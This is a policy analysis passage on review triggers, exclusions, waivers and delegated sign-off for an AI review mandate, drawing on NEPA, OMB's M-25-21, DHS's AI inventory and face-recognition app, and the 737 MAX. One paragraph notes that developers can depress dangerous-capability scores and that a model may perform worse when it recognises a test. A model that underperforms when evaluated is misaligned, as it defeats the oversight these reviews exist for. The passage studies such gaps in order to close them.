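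The changes to evidence and re-examination matter most. An agency can now base an exclusion on a series of predictions that a kind of project would do no harm, without checking whether they came true, and never re-examine it. The 2010 guidance was also weak on re-examination, because a missed review did not invalidate an exclusion. On a seven-year cycle, MMS would have re-examined its 1986 exclusion in 1993, 2000 and 2007, a period in which deepwater technology changed substantially. Under the 2010 guidance, it could have skipped all three reviews and kept using the exclusion.

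CEQ argues in the White House's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* that its new "CE-first" policy will focus analysis "where it's truly needed". But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* that other laws may still require public comment on new exclusions. An agency that skips that step could face lawsuits, and so could the companies that rely on the exclusion, even though the policy is meant to help them.

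### Choosing a trigger for AI

An AI mandate needs a rule for which models must be reviewed. The trigger could be the computing power used in training, a measured capability, the type of use, or a change since the last reviewed version.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold for mandatory reporting under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chip use.

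A developer can stay under a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it, or by training a small model on a large model's outputs and counting only the small one. It can also build on somebody else's model, or shift computing from training to when the model answers. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and escape review. Regulators can therefore reasonably use compute to decide who must notify the government, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a developer is harmless.

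A capability trigger is tied more closely to the actual danger. It might require full review of any model that scores above a set level on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. The trigger can't be applied without a test score, so the mandate must require a short screening test for every model above a low compute threshold. Developers can keep scores down by allowing few attempts, withholding tools or training the model to refuse the exact questions. A model may also perform worse if it can recognize a test. The reviewing office should keep some questions secret, fix the number of attempts and the tools, and test a version without its safety filters. It also needs to replace questions that leak or become too easy.

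Review triggers based on how a system is used suit AI that agencies buy for themselves. For example, the White House budget office's "high-impact AI" category covers federal uses that are a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety. An agency can avoid such a trigger by saying that the system only advises a human, even if that human approves nearly everything in practice. These triggers miss more uses of general-purpose models, because customers find uses after release that no one listed in advance.

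The fourth trigger is a change since the last review, and any mandate for software needs it. A change could mean further training, new tools such as access to a bank account, the removal of a safeguard, or release to a much wider group. Developers can avoid this trigger by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a new review is due when a model's score on a dangerous task rises by five points. Ten updates that add two points each will never trigger a review if the developer compares each version with the one before, although the total rise is 20 points. The mandate must therefore require developers to compare each new version with the last reviewed version.

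Each trigger misses different cases, so meeting any one should be enough to bring a model into review. This will catch some harmless models, which the reviewing office can exempt after a short screening. The office should also be able to call in a model that meets none of the triggers, for instance after a serious incident, but it should be able to exempt a model only through screening or a published exclusion. Pilots, waivers and emergency releases can bypass any trigger, so they need their own limits.

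### Keeping the exclusions honest

Sensible exclusions for AI might cover a corrected typing error in an interface, or a smaller version of a reviewed model with no new abilities. NEPA's test of what "normally" happens would be dangerous here, because a category would pass easily even if one update in a thousand gave users real help with a weapon. An AI exclusion should also require evidence about the worst credible outcome, including evidence from accidents abroad and at other companies, which MMS left out when it set aside Ixtoc I. The exclusion should state its limits in terms an outsider can check, and list facts that trigger a full review regardless of the official's judgment.

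Each use of an exclusion should leave a written record, dated before release. The record should name the exclusion, the facts that make it apply, the last version reviewed and the person who checked for exceptional facts. One page is enough for most updates. Before the reviewing office uses old decisions to justify a new exclusion, it should compare the predictions it made in them with what happened after release, as CEQ asked in 2010.

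Exclusions should expire, perhaps after a year, unless the office renews them based on new evidence. If nobody acts, the full review comes back, so an expiry date on an exclusion protects the review, unlike a sunset clause on the whole mandate. The industry therefore has a reason to supply the evidence for renewal. The office will need enough staff to handle renewals on time, or harmless updates will pile up in the queue.

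Audits can test whether exclusions were correct. Each year, an auditor outside the reviewing office would draw a random sample of excluded cases and give them the full review. If a share *p* of exclusions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 2 percent are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including an error. If one in 10,000 is wrong, even a sample of 300 has only about a 3 percent chance.

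Random audits are good at finding sloppy routine work but nearly useless for finding the rare exclusion that ends in disaster, like the one granted to BP's Macondo well. The auditor should therefore review every use of an exclusion for the most capable models and sample the rest. The statute should also attach a consequence to the results, such as suspending any exclusion whose error rate passes a set level. Otherwise, an agency could publish poor audit results and keep using the exclusion.

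## Limiting pilots, reclassifications, waivers and emergency procedures

A system that meets a trigger can still go unreviewed if an official reclassifies it, calls it a pilot, waives the requirement, or declares an emergency. All four have legitimate uses. For example, an agency may need a small trial to learn whether a tool works, and a fire crew may need to act before an environmental assessment can be completed.

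Outsiders can see how these exceptions work in practice under the federal government's rules for its own AI, which require most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use. Comparing one inventory with the next shows which systems have dropped out of the review, and sometimes why.

### What the budget office requires for high-impact AI

The current rules come from OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). One sentence in it rescinded the Biden administration's OMB memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but M-25-21 kept most of the older memo's protections. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a rare point of continuity between the two administrations.

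M-25-21 applies to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions affecting rights or safety. It presumes that many uses in law enforcement and biometric identification qualify. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system for harm, train its operators, keep humans overseeing it, offer appeals to the people it affects, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document compliance, and OMB told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

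The memo allows three exceptions. Each agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting the use of AI, is involved in all three.

| Exception | Who decides | Main conditions | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification (a use presumed high-impact is found not to be) | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | A summary with the reason |
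| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; a chance to opt out "when possible"; safeguards "where practicable" | Nothing specific to the pilot exemption |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A written finding, based on a risk assessment; yearly certification; a report to OMB within 30 days | A summary with the reason |

The waiver is the hardest of the three to get. The chief AI officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Under M-24-10, reclassification was almost as hard. Only the chief AI officer could approve one, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The newer memo, M-25-21, lets a lower official decide, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks.

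The fourth exception in M-24-10 was the best designed, because someone outside the agency decided whether to grant it and it had a fixed end. An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular use. It had to explain why it couldn't comply, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and how it would finish the work.

### Reclassifying systems that advise a human

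The inventories began with a 2020 executive order that Congress later wrote into law. DHS listed 67 uses of AI in 2023 and 158 active ones in its next inventory, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. By January 2026 it had 205. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS classified 51 of these as high-impact and 108 as not, and labeled the other 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS had therefore released nearly half of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be from the extra safeguards.

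Many of the 46 belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). For most of them, DHS's reason was that the AI only supports a decision and is not the principal basis for it. One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers find people by extracting information from records such as warrants. DHS wrote that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data".

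Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it. One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that scans the border, detects moving objects that are likely to be people, and alerts agents. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they meet, even though DHS says the tower "merely alerts" them.

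The tower is a strong example, but the general argument goes too far. If any influence on a human were enough, nearly every search tool would be high-impact, and under a footnote in M-25-21, AI can be part of an important decision without being a principal basis for it. DHS's position has a similar weakness, because the memo says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the presence of a human reviewer can't settle whether it is. The memo also says "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an AI output and an official's judgment could both qualify.

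In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied the same reasoning to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, even though OMB presumes that AI used in federal employment decisions is high-impact. OPM's test is stricter than DHS's usual explanation because it requires an official to independently review the supporting data and the logic before adopting the AI's work. OPM considered some agencies "overly cautious" and wanted to reassure them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarize and recommend candidates, with a large effect on who gets hired, and still be exempt from the safeguards.

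OPM's test is reasonable if the independent review happens. If a hiring manager with 400 applications reads only the top 20 in an AI ranking, the ranking has decided the outcome for the other 380. Agencies could check for this by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If those decisions differ substantially from the ones officials make after seeing the output, the output is probably a principal basis. A mandate that allows reclassification for "advisory" systems should require this kind of evidence rather than accept a one-sentence assertion on a form.

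### What DHS changed in July 2026

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. It had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), and had changed the status of several systems.

CBP downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. CDT's Tom Bowman said that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and its justification, to the extent that law and government policy allow, so CBP should at least have given a reason.

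DHS did explain its downgrade of another tool, the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when they screen visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. The explanation may be wrong, since the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but outsiders can at least challenge it.

In the same revision, the Transportation Security Administration raised one tool, a screening tool called "Answer Engine", to high-impact and published information on its safeguards. Bowman took this as a sign that reclassification can work. But DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable, even though Bowman thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling.

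ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool is the most important case for pilots. DHS had reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. In January 2026, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, found that the tool's impact assessment and independent evaluation were unfinished and that it had no adequate fail-safe. If these problems remained on April 3, ICE had to stop using the tool. In July, ICE listed it as a pilot instead, without explanation, and deleted all the safeguard fields.

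OMB's exemption is for pilots of "a proposed AI use case", which seems a poor description of a tool that had been operating for about ten months. The opt-out condition also fits poorly, since drivers have little ability to decline to have their license plates photographed. ICE may have cut the program back to a real trial, but even a pilot must apply the safeguards where practicable, and the blank fields don't show which ones ICE applied.

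Some status labels were unreliable. DHS had listed a Coast Guard camera system for spotting people in distress at sea as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. In January 2026, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then reported in July that the tool had been in use since June 2025. These could be clerical errors. But when an exemption depends on a label, a wrong label can exempt a system that should be reviewed, and the agency that fills in the label benefits from the exemption.

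The deadline may also have done some good. Between January and July, ICE retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened résumés. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether the deadline contributed to these retirements. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

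### A waiver that reaches the prohibited uses

DHS also has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, which it first issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to CDO Magazine, the uses it prohibits outright include "unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring" and profiling people in retaliation for exercising their constitutional rights.

A revised version took effect in September 2026. It kept the ban on improper mass surveillance with minimal changes. But FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that it also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy".

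Bowman objects that the officer can lift a prohibition indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks the "consistent with law" limit is too weak, because a capable officer could write a justification that explains away any conflict.

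In one respect, that limit is stronger than the critics acknowledge. M-25-21 is a government-wide policy, so a DHS waiver cannot exempt a system from OMB's safeguards unless it also meets OMB's conditions, including yearly certification and a public summary. If DHS skipped those steps, it would violate the directive as well as M-25-21.

The critics are right about rules that exist only in the directive. Other laws already forbid unlawful surveillance, and no waiver can permit it, so the directive's ban on "unlawful or improper" surveillance adds protection only against surveillance that is lawful but improper. The officer can now waive that protection. OMB's rules on notice and renewal don't apply to such a waiver, because they cover only waivers of OMB's own requirements.

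In the month the revision took effect, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. FedScoop did not report a waiver for the contract, but the public would have more reason to trust ICE's check if the directive required DHS to announce any waiver.

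### Emergencies under NEPA

The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) allow an official to act without any NEPA review when there is an imminent threat to life, property or important natural or cultural resources. The official must still consider the probable environmental consequences and ways to reduce the harm. For less urgent emergency actions, the department can make "alternative arrangements", which replace the normal review with a different one.

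In April 2025, the Interior Department used alternative arrangements much more broadly, to speed up permits for energy and mining projects. It relied on the national energy emergency President Trump had declared in January. The new procedures allowed about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for a full impact statement, compared with the one year and two years that NEPA normally allows. In May, the department approved Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, after an 11-day review.

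The energy emergency is a declaration that the president can renew every year, whereas a wildfire is visible to anyone and ends. Its definition of energy included coal, oil and uranium but not wind or solar power, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to relieve a shortage as fast as possible. Fifteen states challenged the declaration in court in May 2025, arguing that there was no energy emergency.

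Interior also gave its exceptions a firmer legal footing than most of its ordinary procedures. It moved most of its NEPA rules into a handbook so that it could change them more quickly, but kept the emergency provision and the rules on categorical exclusions as regulations, partly to avoid doubt that they were still valid. A future secretary could therefore change most review steps by editing the handbook, but would need a rulemaking to narrow the emergency exception.

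### Exemptions that Congress grants

Congress makes exceptions too, and both parties vote for them. In October 2024, President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which had sponsors from both parties and exempted certain federally subsidized semiconductor factories from NEPA, including those that started construction by the end of that year. A 2005 law goes further and lets the secretary of homeland security waive any legal requirement in order to build barriers at the border. Republican administrations have used it repeatedly, and in October 2023 the Biden administration used it to waive 26 federal laws, including NEPA, for a stretch of barrier in Texas.

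The Advancing American AI Act exempts the Defense Department from the AI inventory. The department promised in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) to identify its risky uses of AI and apply OMB's safeguards to them anyway. But without an inventory, outsiders cannot make the comparison that exposed the changes at DHS.

A statutory exemption is more transparent than a quiet reclassification because it has a date and a text, and voters can find out who supported it. It is also harder to reverse, so sponsors of an AI mandate should expect requests for exemptions and try to limit each one to named projects or a fixed period. Congress did this in the chip law by setting a construction deadline.

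### Drafting the exceptions

An agency that wants to avoid a review will use whichever exception requires the least work. If waivers need a signed risk assessment but pilots need only a new label, the agency will label its systems pilots. A drafter should therefore start by making the exceptions about equally demanding, apart from the one for true emergencies.

The law should contain a closed list of reasons for granting an exception, and require the official to choose one and give the facts behind it. "An unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" is too loose, because almost any delay impedes some operation. The law should expressly exclude a missed deadline, the cost of the review and a competitor's release date as reasons.

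Exceptions to review should have an expiry date. A pilot could last at most 180 days, counted from the system's first real use, whatever its label at the time. Under that rule, the pilot of ICE's license plate tool would have expired in March 2026, and moving the tool back to pilot status in July would not have given it more time. M-24-10's extension is a good model for waivers because it was limited to one year and could not be renewed. When an exception expires, the system should have to stop until the review is finished.

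**Public notice.** An exception should take effect only when the agency publishes it. The border law grants broad waiver power, but a waiver has no force until it appears in the Federal Register. This gives officials who want an exception a reason to publish it promptly. The agency should also have to keep earlier entries online, so that readers can still see which safeguards it reported before a downgrade. If publishing the full notice would expose a security weakness, the agency could send it to the responsible committees in Congress and publish only that an exception exists and when it ends.

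Chief AI officers are supposed to promote AI and also decide when to waive its safeguards. A second official, such as the head of the privacy office, should have to agree to each waiver in writing. That official shouldn't report to the chief AI officer or have a stake in the project.

Pilots need a cap on how many people they can affect, and waivers need a cap on how many can be active at once, which forces an agency to save them for the cases that matter most. An agency with 50 high-impact systems and a cap of five waivers would have to end one before granting a sixth. The cap has to count systems rather than documents, because M-24-10 let a chief AI officer waive requirements for a group of similar systems at once. Reclassifications should not be capped, because some systems do not belong in the category and a cap would force an agency to mislabel them. A high rate of reclassification,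 like the 46 of 97 at DHS, should instead lead to an outside audit of the decisions.

Emergency releases need a separate rule, because waiting for review can be more dangerous than releasing without it. Suppose a developer discovers that attackers can remove a model's safeguards, and has a fix ready. The law could let the developer release the fix at once if it tells the reviewing office within 24 hours and submits test results within two weeks. The release should contain only the changes needed to remove the danger, with no new abilities. If the tests show that the fix made things worse, or the developer doesn't submit the results, it should have to withdraw the new version and restrict access to the old one until the office has reviewed a replacement.

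## Deciding who signs off: delegation to the body that wants the technology

An ordinary review has the same conflict of interest as a chief AI officer's waiver if the agency that wants a technology also decides whether the review is complete. This happened at DHS in 2025 with Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app.

### What the app does

An ICE agent photographs someone's face with a phone app, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which holds photos of people entering the country. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app searches DHS's main biometric database for the prints. According to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, a match can return a name, date of birth, possible citizenship status and family relationships. The app also records where the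 encounter took place. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

CBP built the app and runs the matching, while ICE uses it on the street. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) classifies the app as high-impact and lists May 20, 2025 as the date ICE began using it, but ICE's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review are still listed as "in-progress". ICE explains in the entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models because they belong to CBP.

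### How the sign-off moved

Before 2025, DHS's central Privacy Office had the final say on each component's screening forms (PTAs), and the chief privacy officer approved full assessments. For example, acting chief privacy officer Jonathan Cantor was the reviewing official on the 2019 *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Advance Passenger Information System (APIS)*, which covers CBP's data on bus and rail passengers.

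On March 3, 2025, CBP took over authority for these decisions about its own systems, under guidance from the new chief privacy officer, Roman Jankowski. The change probably reached beyond CBP, since USCIS's own privacy office completed the form for SAVE that September. In February 2026, WIRED reported, based on DHS records, that the department had approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its centralized privacy reviews, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

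None of this required a new law. Section 208 lets the head of each agency choose who reviews a PIA. Bolten's rule against letting a system's buyer approve its PIA does not cover the PTA. An agency can therefore follow that rule and still let an office that wants the system decide that the system needs no new PIA.

### The decision that old documents were enough

The privacy officers of CBP and ICE made that decision for Mobile Fortify. They wrote that the app "is privacy sensitive and requires a Privacy Impact Assessment" and that it also required a system of records notice. They then found that existing documents met both requirements.

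One of those documents was a May 2019 PIA for ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. In a letter to Jankowski, EPIC (2025) and 24 other groups pointed out that this PIA covered biometrics from "investigation subjects and/or individuals subject to removal", people ICE already knew about. But ICE had told its officers to use Mobile Fortify on people whose identity they did not know.

The PTA was frank about what the app would do:

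- ICE would not let people decline a scan, and agents would give no privacy notice when they took a photo or fingerprints.
- Agents could scan anyone they encountered, whatever the person's citizenship.
- CBP would keep every photo and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people who matched nothing.

At ports of entry, by contrast, US citizens can decline CBP's face scan, and CBP keeps their photos only until it verifies their identity, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

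Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face?* (2025) reports that the PTA justified scanning citizens by saying an officer cannot know someone's status before checking it. That is a fair reason for the scan, but it does not explain why CBP should keep the photo for 15 years after the check has shown that the person is a citizen.

Published accounts disagree about when the officers completed the PTA, and the date matters because CBP gained its new authority in March. Biometric Update and Reason give February 2025, while EPIC gives May 12. May is more likely. The February date may come from the template, since the PTA that USCIS completed for SAVE in September 2025 carries the DHS version number "02-2025". If May 12 is right, the officers finished eight days before ICE started using the app. A check that compared only those two dates would miss that nobody had written a new assessment.

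The public learned about the decision through a records request by the news site 404 Media. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*, DHS has since told staff to label PTAs as drafts so that it can withhold them, and has reportedly removed several career CBP officials who objected.

The central office might not have decided differently. It had the final say for most of the time that ICE's ankle-monitor program relied on another system's PIA, and Jankowski, who would have headed the review of Mobile Fortify, was the official who delegated the decision. But the old procedure would at least have given the PTA a second reader who worked for neither agency. That reader would only have had to compare the groups of people covered by the two documents.

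### How agents used it

Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS has used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes footage of Border Patrol agents using face recognition on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had said they would trust a match over a birth certificate. CBP is more cautious with its own technology. EPIC noted that CBP officers check identity documents when there is a problem with a face match at the border. The committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* adds that ICE sent the app into the field while it was still in beta testing. Committee staff were promoting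 a bill to restrict the app, but the unfinished tests in DHS's own inventory also support this claim.

Agents also used the app beyond its stated purpose of finding noncitizens whom ICE could deport. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed with three people who had watched immigration agents, alleges that agents in Minnesota scanned observers with Mobile Fortify. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says that in January 2026 a Border Patrol agent addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later DHS revoked her membership in Global Entry, its fast lane for trusted travelers. The complaint doesn't establish that the agent used Mobile Fortify on Cleland or that the encounter caused the revocation.

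In an April 2026 letter to a member of Congress, ICE confirmed part of the broader allegation. It said it had collected information to identify people around protests who might obstruct its operations, and that it collects identifying information, including biometrics, from people its officers engage with but do not arrest. Identifying an observer is a different purpose from finding someone to deport, so the app should have gone back for a new screening.

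The group of users was growing too. The PTA limited access to ICE officers, a few CBP administrators and selected officers helping with removals. But *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer a face-recognition app to potentially more than 1,000 other agencies. A separate PTA covers that app, which Biometric Update thinks is probably Mobile Fortify under another name.

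### The missing face-recognition directive

DHS once had a second set of rules that could have caught these problems. Directive 026-11, issued on September 11, 2023, created an approval process for face-recognition tools, prohibited "wide-scale monitoring", and barred officials from using a match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement. It also required bias tests and oversight by the privacy and civil rights offices, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

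The directive disappeared from DHS's website in February 2025, but accounts of the date differ. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* reports that WIRED put the removal about three weeks after President Trump's inauguration, but also says that the directive was still online on February 14, 25 days after the inauguration. Illinois alleges that DHS rescinded it on or before February 14. EPIC used archived copies of the web page to date the removal to between February 14 and 19. Those copies can't show when the policy itself ended, so the accounts are compatible if DHS withdrew the directive first and deleted the file a few days later.

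Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that DHS called the removal website maintenance and said its policy had not changed. If so, the directive still applied when ICE deployed Mobile Fortify, and trusting a match over a birth certificate would be hard to reconcile with it. Otherwise, DHS dropped a department-wide safeguard without telling anyone. In November 2025, EPIC and the other groups asked Jankowski whether the directive was still in force.

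About the app, DHS told 404 Media that it "is not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Nine Democratic senators had sent ICE a list of questions in September 2025. Senator Markey's office complained in a later letter that DHS and its agencies had refused to respond meaningfully.

### Applicants and states under NEPA

Delegation under NEPA has a longer history, and it separates two things that DHS ran together, writing the study and signing it off.

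An early case also concerned a power line, which New York's state power authority wanted to build. The Federal Power Commission circulated the authority's own environmental statement instead of having its staff write one. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the commission had given up a significant part of its responsibility and warned that an applicant's statement could rest on "self-serving assumptions".

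CEQ's 1978 regulations let applicants draft the shorter environmental assessment but not the full impact statement. The agency had to write the statement itself or choose a contractor that declared it had no financial stake in the outcome. CEQ dropped the ban on applicants drafting impact statements in 2020, and since 2023 the National Environmental Policy Act has required agencies to let project sponsors draft either document, subject to the agency's evaluation.

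Whether this delegation works depends largely on how well the agency evaluates the applicant's information. An applicant may slant the facts, but an agency can also overlook facts the applicant has given it, as one did with BP's worst-case spill figure for the Macondo well.

Highway law goes further and lets states take over the sign-off. Under a program that began as a pilot in 2005, a state transportation department can assume the federal government's NEPA duties for road projects. California was the first, in 2007. The department usually wants the road built, so its conflict of interest is as clear as CBP's.

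Congress attached conditions that CBP never faced. The state must accept the jurisdiction of federal courts over its decisions. Federal officials audit it in each of the first four years and monitor it afterward. The agreement has a limited term, and the federal government can end it early if the state does the job badly.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found participating states' claims that the program had made their reviews faster questionable, partly because the states had no sound baseline for comparison. Even if the reviews were faster, that would not show they were good. The better argument for the program is that opponents of a road can still read the study and sue the body that signed it.

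### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the final signature on Boeing's 737 MAX but lost track of an important part of the design.

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety standards. The law lets the agency delegate much of that work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

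One new feature was MCAS, software that used readings from a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move it at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

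The House committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

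Delegation was only one cause. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the information didn't reach the right colleagues, which can also happen in an agency that does all its own work. But by delegating, the FAA had left much of its knowledge of the aircraft with a company that had a strong commercial reason to finish quickly.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and they can speak to FAA staff directly. Managers who interfere with these employees risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked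 the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The law has not removed the pressure entirely. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had left managers less opportunity to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

### What delegation is good for

The best argument for delegation is that the alternative may be unaffordable. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate panel that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending the existing system, so his estimate may be high, but even a quarter of it would be a lot to ask of Congress.

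Expertise is another reason to delegate. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any regulator will, and CBP's privacy staff know its databases. An AI developer has the unreleased model, the computers to run it and the people who trained it. A regulator that ran every test itself would probably run fewer and worse ones.

Delegation also saves time on routine cases. The central Privacy Office took about two months to clear DHS's web form for reporting computer break-ins. A component could have reached the same answer in an afternoon, and a mistake would have done little harm.

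An agency can get most of these benefits by delegating the work while keeping the sign-off. Suppose a reviewing office receives 200 cases a year, and a full study takes one person four weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, the office would need about 17 people to do every study itself. If the developers write the studies and one person at the office spends a week checking each, it would need four or five people, though they would have to be good enough to notice what a study leaves out.

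### Conditions for delegating safely

An AI mandate should let developers and agencies run tests and draft studies, but prohibit any body that builds, buys or uses a system from signing off on that system's review. The prohibition should be in the statute because guidance was enough to give CBP its authority.

The prohibition must also cover the screening decision. Otherwise an agency can leave formal approval with an independent office but decide for itself that no system needs that office's review. A finding that an older review covers a new system deserves particular suspicion, because one sentence is enough to avoid a new review. The law could require officials to quote the passages in the older review that cover the new system's purpose, its users, the people it affects and the data it keeps. Mobile Fortify's privacy officers would have struggled to find such a passage about strangers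 on the street in the 2019 PIA.

For low-risk cases, a reviewing office might reasonably delegate the sign-off as well. It should first publish the delegation and the classes of system it covers, then re-examine a sample of the decisions. The highway program's other terms would also suit this arrangement: a fixed period, a right to end the delegation early, and a requirement that the delegate defend its decisions in court.

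The people who sign off need protection from those who want their approval. The reviewing office should approve their appointments, and the project's managers should have no say in their pay, promotion or dismissal. They also need a way to report problems directly to the office and a duty to do so. The four Boeing employees who knew about the simulator test may have thought reporting it was somebody else's job.

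Changes to a system need the same treatment. MCAS became more powerful after the FAA first looked at it, and Mobile Fortify acquired new uses and perhaps new users. Before any change in a system's abilities, purpose or users takes effect, the developer should have to report it directly to the person who will sign off, not just to someone else in the same office.

Finally, the office should be able to take back delegated authority in stages, since a regulator that can only revoke it completely will hesitate to act. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks. An AI office could alternate reviews in the same way with a developer whose reports have proved unreliable, which would let it compare the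 developer's findings directly with its own.

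## Protecting the reviewing office: reorganization, leadership change and staffing

An independent sign-off offers little protection if the office that gives it has no director, too few staff or no money. A president or a department secretary can cause any of these problems without changing the law that requires the review.

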